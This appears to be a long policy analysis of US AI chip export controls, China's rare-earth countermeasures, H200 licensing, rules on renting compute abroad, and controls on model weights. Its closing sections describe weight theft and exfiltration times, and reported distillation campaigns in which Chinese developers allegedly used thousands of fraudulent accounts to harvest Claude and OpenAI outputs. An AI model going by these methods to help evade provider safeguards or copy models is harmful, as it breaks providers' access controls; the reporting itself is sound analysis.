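Chinese buyers could still get chips through countries with few controls. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to regulate AI chip sales worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a system with three levels of access. Close allies could buy chips without a licence. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would normally get none. The bureau would usually approve sales to any other country until that country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. For most countries, the allocation through 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

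Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries. Companies that received it had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States.

The Trump administration dropped the rule, which would have rationed American chips worldwide, in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said it would burden American firms and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The administration still wanted to keep Chinese chips from replacing American ones, and on the same day BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American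 technology to make them.

### Chips and rare earths on the same table

In April 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world, with the highest on China. Beijing responded by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers in the United States and Europe soon ran short. Also in April, Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

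The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* argues that Chinese pressure worked. China closed its market to American goods, counting on complaints from farm states, and its mineral controls threatened to shut down the American car industry. The Trump administration lowered its tariffs and narrowed some planned export restrictions. The European Union, by contrast, accepted high American tariffs in exchange for access to the US market.

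In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. The government was now bargaining with a control it had justified on security grounds. Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

Lutnick also said that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that was likely to confirm Beijing's fears. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In September they told large firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

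The largest escalation came that autumn. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. On October 9, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on goods that foreign companies make with Chinese material. Manufacturers in any country would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. Chinese officials would decide case by case on sales for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses. China had borrowed the American method of claiming authority over foreign-made goods and had chosen a similar chip threshold.

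The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese had "pointed a bazooka at the supply chains" of the free world. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but on October 30 he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its new ownership rule, each for a year. China's April licensing requirements and the main American chip controls stayed in force.

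Restricting mineral exports had a drawback for China too, because it gave customers a reason to find other suppliers. After the October announcement, the European Union's chamber of commerce in China surveyed its members and found that one in three were looking to move their sourcing out of the country, according to The Signal. In July, the Pentagon had already bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. New refineries take years to build, but China's share of the market is more likely to fall now that its customers have seen how China can use it as leverage.

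### The H200 decision

After the Busan meeting, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the first. Nvidia's newest chips exceed both.

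An exporter had to meet several conditions before BIS would consider an application:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The sales could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced kind for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of every shipment to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the application claimed.
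- The Chinese customer had to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The sale could not breach the existing rules against military uses and military users.

The volume cap was less strict than it sounds because it applied to each product separately and was based on American purchases, including H200s already delivered. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy half a million.

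The testing requirement protected against mislabelled chips, but testing in the United States could not establish who would use a chip in China. BIS relied on the exporter's certifications and the Chinese buyer's own checks for that. Applicants also had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, so each sale would give Washington information about who was using Chinese computing power. This is a modest example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

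Testing also brought the Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, so the government could charge a 25 percent import tariff on them before they went on to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this as part of the arrangement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge on the sale would have been hard to defend.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' purchases outside China. A Chinese company could apply to install H200s in China, but BIS would normally refuse a licence for its data centre in Malaysia. In May and November 2026, BIS issued further measures on overseas subsidiaries and rented computing.

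### Beijing limits what it is allowed to buy

Washington approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Beijing then held back most of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

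By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Chinese officials had reportedly told firms in July that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Beijing seems to have wanted foreign chips only for training, which Chinese chips handled worst.

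The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended in October. That comes to $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the normal price. If the estimate is right, the stockpile must include chips from earlier quarters or other sellers.

In November, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne reports that Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Analysts quoted by Tao expected the halt to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips for inference.

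### How much the controls have restricted China's supply

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the export controls, but its scale is poorly known. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

For years, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said with certainty that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. His admission is evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not show how much.

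Prices suggest that smuggling falls far short of demand. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. One with newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia isn't allowed to sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. Both figures come from one person quoted by AsiaOne. Growing demand for AI would have raised prices anyway, but buyers would hardly pay so much if they could easily get chips another way.

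China's chip production is harder to estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of processors that TSMC had unknowingly made for it through an intermediary. If Kessler was right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong outnumber Huawei's 2025 production by three to one. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, but it may not meet that target.

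Chinese companies still want American chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The cards cost about $12,000 each and are weak enough to export legally. The controls have therefore changed which American chips China buys but have not fully ended its dependence on them.

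### Effects on Chinese models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The next year, according to the Financial Times, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. This fits Beijing's later division between training and inference chips, and suggests buying more domestic processors would not have solved DeepSeek's problem.

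Chinese firms have since made progress on inference. An open-source software project lists several Huawei systems that can run DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Tao. The Chinese analysts Tao quotes still describe large-scale training as difficult.

Chinese models were only four to eight months behind American ones in 2026, and critics can reasonably ask what four years of controls have achieved. The gap doesn't show what an effective ban would do, because Chinese developers had stockpiled chips before each deadline, bought A800s and H20s legally and rented computing abroad. A model also reflects the chips that its developer obtained a year or two earlier. Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on guessing how good Chinese models would be if Nvidia had been free to sell everything.

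The controls have probably hurt Chinese firms' ability to serve customers and run experiments more than their best test scores. A laboratory with few chips can still produce a strong model by putting most of them into one large training run, but that leaves fewer for trying out ideas or running the model for millions of users, neither of which model rankings measure.

### Protecting a lead or giving up leverage

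Tight controls have support in both American parties. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that the race to control machine intelligence will have a winner and the United States must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also wants to rein in AI at home, but agrees that China's army should not have American chips. Someone can accept the basic argument for controls without believing in a final winner, because a government can stop chips at a border and China still lacks the best lithography machines.

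Huang, who wants to keep China dependent on American hardware, has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Part of that dependence exists because developers write their programs for Nvidia's software and switching is expensive. If American rules force them to switch, they may not come back, and Huawei will gain the customers and experience it needs to improve. Washington would then lose both the revenue and the power to threaten a cutoff later.

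The evidence supports part of Huang's argument. The controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a strong reason to try domestic chips, and Beijing has put more money into making them. The state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in its third round in 2024, roughly as much as in its first two rounds combined. But the first round was in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls probably sped up its efforts to build one.

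The H200 episode is more damaging to the claim that sales keep China dependent. Washington offered a much better chip than the H20, and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing turned most of the shipments away. Sales can't keep China dependent on chips that its government refuses to let in. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing became so wary only because of the earlier bans. That may be true, but lifting a ban doesn't restore the trust that existed before it, so the argument that sales keep China dependent was stronger in 2022 than it is now.

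In 2025, China's hold on rare earths limited how far Washington was willing to go with chip controls. Supporters of the controls overlook this limit when they treat the American lead in chips as something Washington can protect by itself. China faces a similar limit, because every cutoff of rare earths encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. Neither government can hurt the other without also harming itself, so their relationship is closer to the mutual dependence of a security complex than to a race.

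So far the controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, and they have probably delayed some models. They have also strengthened a domestic chip industry whose products still can't replace Nvidia's for training. Whether the controls benefit the United States overall depends mostly on timing. If AI's most important advances come within the next two or three years, even leaky controls could matter a great deal, because Chinese factories won't catch up that soon. If the competition lasts for decades, the customers and influence that American firms are losing may matter more than the delay.

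## Chinese firms' use of rented computing in third countries

A Chinese developer that cannot import restricted chips can still train models on them abroad, either by renting time at a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore or by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Until November 2026 the American controls barely restricted renting, and for about a year exporters disagreed over whether the controls covered foreign subsidiaries.

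### How a developer trains a model abroad

Suppose a Malaysian company buys several thousand Nvidia chips, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and signs a contract with a developer in Beijing. The developer sends its code and training data over the network, or carries them there on hard drives, and its engineers run the training from China. When training ends, they download the weights. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in 40 minutes. The developer gets the same model it would have got by importing the chips, though the chips never entered China.

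Chinese firms have strong reasons to rent computing abroad. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, put American chip production for the year at the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. American production is therefore 43 to 111 times Huawei's, but Rhodium Group's projections imply that the United States has only about six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the first covers a single year's production and many American chips go to other countries. Still, the difference suggests that most of the compute available to Chinese firms comes from foreign chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rented.

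### Why the controls missed renting

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, and repeated this in 2014. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad, or letting foreigners download software or technology. Shipping Nvidia's chips to Malaysia was therefore an export to Malaysia, but renting out their computing capacity to a company in Beijing was not a further export.

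BIS could have used conditions on its chip licences to restrict renting, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, but it had not done so. It had even less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

Carnegie suggests that Washington may have left these gaps open on purpose. Chinese companies that rent American computing reveal something about what they are doing, pay American firms, and can be cut off later. Washington has to choose between Farrell and Newman's two effects, because cutting off access (the chokepoint) ends the view that access provided (the panopticon). The argument is stronger for American cloud companies, whose records Washington can demand, than for Singaporean or Malaysian operators, which may tell Washington very little about their customers.

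### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

Buying chips through a subsidiary should have been harder for Chinese firms than renting computing. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

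On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS maintained that it had applied all along.

By then hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone through. That estimate comes from one anonymous Reuters source in the chip supply chain, cited in Tolomia (2026), *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. It is as large as the higher estimates of smuggling into China in 2024. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already explained the requirement in a letter. If so, the confusion presumably mattered more to the server makers and resellers between Nvidia and the final buyer.

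The guidance did little about chips that were already in place. It allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using them until further notice, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS neither defined the term nor said how long the permission would last. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained that BIS had also not required foundries such as TSMC to check closely whether they were making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. Chinese developers that owned no chips could still rent them.

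### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced a much broader measure on November 16, 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is very unusual and suggests that other parts of the administration had lost patience with the Commerce Department. The measure is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. It took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

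BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access by controlling chip shipments, though some news reports describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or through an intermediary, to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

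Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the control works:

- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across a data centre. Linked data centres count as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence, even if it was not the original buyer.
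- Data centres that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they face "future export restrictions".
- Exporters cannot use the usual exemption for foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the chips are used for. Kot describes the same problem in the arms-race literature, but for exported servers rather than rented ones.

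The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 Nvidia H200s or 2,400 of the older A100s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H200s, for a total of 32 million TPP. A developer that stayed just under the threshold would need about five months to do the same training, which took DeepSeek two. Frontier models now take far more computing than V3 did, so the threshold would probably stop a developer from training one in a single place but allow experiments and smaller models.

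A developer might also rent several small blocks of computing from unconnected operators. That could work for inference, because different machines can answer different users. It would work badly for a large training run, because data centres connected closely enough to handle one would probably count as linked.

The second main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

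BIS also made it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which addresses at least part of McGuire's complaint. Chinese firms can apparently still rent computing inside the United States, because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills that the American Action Forum describes as attempts to close regulatory gaps, deals with remote access.

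The new rule came at an awkward time for diplomacy, days before President Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. It imposed a control based on who owns a company. A week earlier, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) had prolonged the suspension of a different ownership-based control, its rule on companies half owned by listed organisations, until January 10, 2027. That suspension was one of the concessions in the Busan truce.

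### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Under the rule, chip sellers are expected to know their customers' customers. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why that is difficult. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A rental company would be good cover for smuggling because it has a reason to order chips in large quantities. Until November it could also lawfully rent to Chinese companies, so an outsider who found that a Chinese company was using its chips could not tell whether they were in Malaysia or in China.

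Washington also acted slowly on its suspicions. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted it to act. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on November 23. By then the affair had leaked to the public, and Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He had returned by early December.

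Sending restricted chips to China without a licence had been illegal since 2022. If the reports are right, BIS already had the legal power to act against Megaspeed but chose to wait, and a new rule does not address that delay. The number of chips diverted may be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the firm's data to report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Even spread over several years, this is well above the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

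In the first weeks, companies did much of the enforcing themselves and went further than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, says that sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a licence. Sellers had reason to be stricter, because refusing one customer loses them little compared with what they might lose by misjudging one.

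SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to a news site's summary of the firm's work (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of this disruption may be temporary, since nobody yet knows how readily BIS will grant licences.

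SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run inference overseas. That would reverse Beijing's apparent plan to save American chips for training, and leave developers doing their hardest work on whatever chips they can get in China.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

How much rented computing matters by 2030 depends on future US policy and on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group modelled two policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through hyperscalers, the largest American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. The figures below are ratios of the compute installed in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms from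 all sources.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | rises from 6 to 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if China's chip industry disappoints. In that case, the United States' lead in 2030 is 17 to one with strict enforcement and five to one without it. If the industry does well, the lead is five to one with strict enforcement and three to one without it.

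If being cut off is what drives China to build a successful chip industry, as Huang argues, then Washington could be choosing between the strict policy with fast Chinese growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. Both end at five to one in the table, which weakens the case for strict enforcement. The strict policy would still have produced a wider gap in 2027, but this could be only a temporary advantage except to someone who expects full recursive self-improvement around then, for whom it could be decisive. Chinese chip output probably depends on more than American policy, though, since Beijing was already determined to replace foreign chips.

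Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting. Even a government that wanted to sell Chinese firms more compute would need to do this, because the firms would have less reason to negotiate for access on American terms if they could get the same chips from an operator that didn't vet its customers. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

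### What host countries in Southeast Asia stand to lose

Data centres bring a host country investment, construction work and a place in an industry it could not have built by itself. Chinese customers helped to make them profitable. To the Malaysian government, renting computers to a Chinese company looked much like renting it an office, and American law treated the two much the same way until November 2026.

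Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the new controls would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres across the region, and he expects that Malaysia could suffer most, with effects in Thailand and Indonesia too (Park, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, "US takes aim at Southeast Asian data centres"). BIS has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status under American export rules.

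Malaysia had already brought its policy somewhat closer to Washington's. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which addresses smuggling but not renting. On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips. Under such a law, Malaysia would learn who uses the computers on its soil, which any government might want to know, and its officials could do the checking instead of American ones. Singapore was reviewing the American controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

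The rule raises a sensitive issue of sovereignty, because a Malaysian company may now need the US government's permission to change the tenants of its own building. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises American policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology. When the AI Diffusion Rule proposed worldwide quotas, Harithas (2025) thought the countries in its middle tier might jointly pursue a "Third Way" between the two powers.

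For now, such a bloc would have trouble finding chips. Huawei makes too few to supply China, let alone Malaysia and Brazil, so countries that reject American terms would realistically have fewer advanced chips. If Chinese output grows as fast as Rhodium assumes, host countries could play one supplier off against the other, and American threats to cut them off would carry less weight. Washington may therefore do best to bargain with them in the next few years, while taking care not to offend them.

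### The Gulf states' bargain

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with Washington more directly. They have money, cheap energy and state-backed companies that can make commitments on their governments' behalf. The Emirati company G42, whose Chinese connections had worried American officials, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

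In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, G42's allotment would use less than 2 percent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Approving chips in small instalments like this preserves American leverage, because Washington can ask who is using the previous chips each time a company wants to buy more. The November 2026 rule also keeps advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under licence, because it restores the older requirement for a group of states that includes both.

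The Gulf states gain earlier access to American chips than most countries. Their main risk is that a later US administration stops granting licences after they have paid for the data centres. They have given up some Chinese technology in exchange but kept their ties with China, which buys much of their oil. Their bargain suggests that governments will trade some independence for compute if the conditions are specific and the reward is large. The United States has mostly offered Southeast Asian countries the restrictions without a data-centre campus in return.

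### Territory without proximity

Brazil is the most unusual of the five countries on the list. It is on the other side of the world from China, thousands of kilometres from the United States, and not involved in East Asia's disputes. Security complex theory expects most states to be drawn into their neighbours' conflicts, but Brazil has entered the one between the United States and China because its data centres contain computing hardware that Chinese firms might use remotely.

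A data centre cannot be moved to another country. It needs land, a great deal of electricity and the permission of a government, which can inspect it, tax it or shut it down. But its users can be anywhere, and can switch to a data centre in another country by signing a new contract. If Malaysia expels its Chinese tenants, some will look for space in a country that BIS has not listed yet. Controls on particular countries will tend to follow demand from one host to the next, which is presumably why the new rule also depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

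In the regional theory, an outside power penetrates a region by taking sides in local quarrels. With rented computing, a local business instead brings a quarrel between two outside powers into a country that had no stake in it. This also gives the country some influence over both powers. Washington can decide by itself who needs a licence, but it depends on the operator's honesty and the Malaysian government's help to find out who is really using a server in Johor.

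## Controls on models that can be copied or reached from abroad

A model's abilities can leave a country over an ordinary internet connection, while chips have to be physically shipped. A developer may publish the model's weights, a spy may steal them, or a rival may buy access to the model and distil it by training another model on its outputs. Publication and theft give the recipient the whole model. Distillation yields only an imitation, but it needs no break-in, and the distiller can look like any other customer.

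### Stolen weights

In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is the best-known case of AI theft, but the files described the chips and software in Google's data centres and did not include model weights. The recipients would still have had to build something with the files, whereas stolen weights would be ready to run.

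Over a fast connection, a thief could copy the weights of a 3-terabyte model in 40 minutes, the same time it takes to download a model of that size from a rented data centre. If the developer limits traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the theft takes 28 days. The developer then has far more time to notice it, but the limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

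American export law offers another protection, because its deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the part of a model that fits this law best. But a strict control could bar some of the researchers who make the models safer, and discourage foreign talent from coming. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent. The rule would exclude far fewer people, because it doesn't apply to citizens or permanent residents.

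The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

### What DeepSeek changed in Washington and Beijing

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. That figure left out salaries, experiments and chip purchases, but it alarmed investors, and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

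President Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Critics of the chip controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while supporters wanted to tighten them. Three months after the release, Washington restricted the H20 chip. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, offered another explanation for R1, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

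An interagency committee later approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held back the listing, along with those of more than 100 other Chinese companies, to avoid friction with Beijing. Experts cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) welcomed the delay as a sign of steadier relations. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to get American technology, but anyone could still have run the models it had already published.

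The release turned DeepSeek from a little-known company into a national success in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping in February 2025. Local governments and state companies rushed to install the model. Other developers followed DeepSeek's example, including Baidu, which published weights that June although its founder had long defended closed models. American companies also responded, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

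### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Liang said in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while, and that publishing helps it attract talented people. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Foreign customers can run the model on their own computers, so they needn't send their data to China, and a company short of chips can still win users abroad. But it gives up much of the income, since other firms can sell access to the same model.

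The strategy has won users. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The 61 percent figure overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments have also adopted the models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates therefore still rely on Chinese weights, even though the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

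Beijing encourages developers to publish their models but regulates AI services at home. Developers must pass a security assessment and register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. They had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The review covers services in China, not what foreigners do with downloaded copies.

American policy also favours open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights but encouraged them to do so, because open models could become global standards and so have strategic value. The main worry in Washington is that Chinese models will become those standards. American companies can still use Chinese models, although Congress has begun to question them about it.

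Export law gives American developers another reason to release their model weights publicly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations exempt software that has spread widely. A developer that releases its weights to everyone might therefore escape controls that apply to a competitor that keeps its model on a guarded server, where it is easier to monitor.

### The distillation allegations

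In 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service, Just Security reports. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to hide it, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic published much more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the requests concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's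 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

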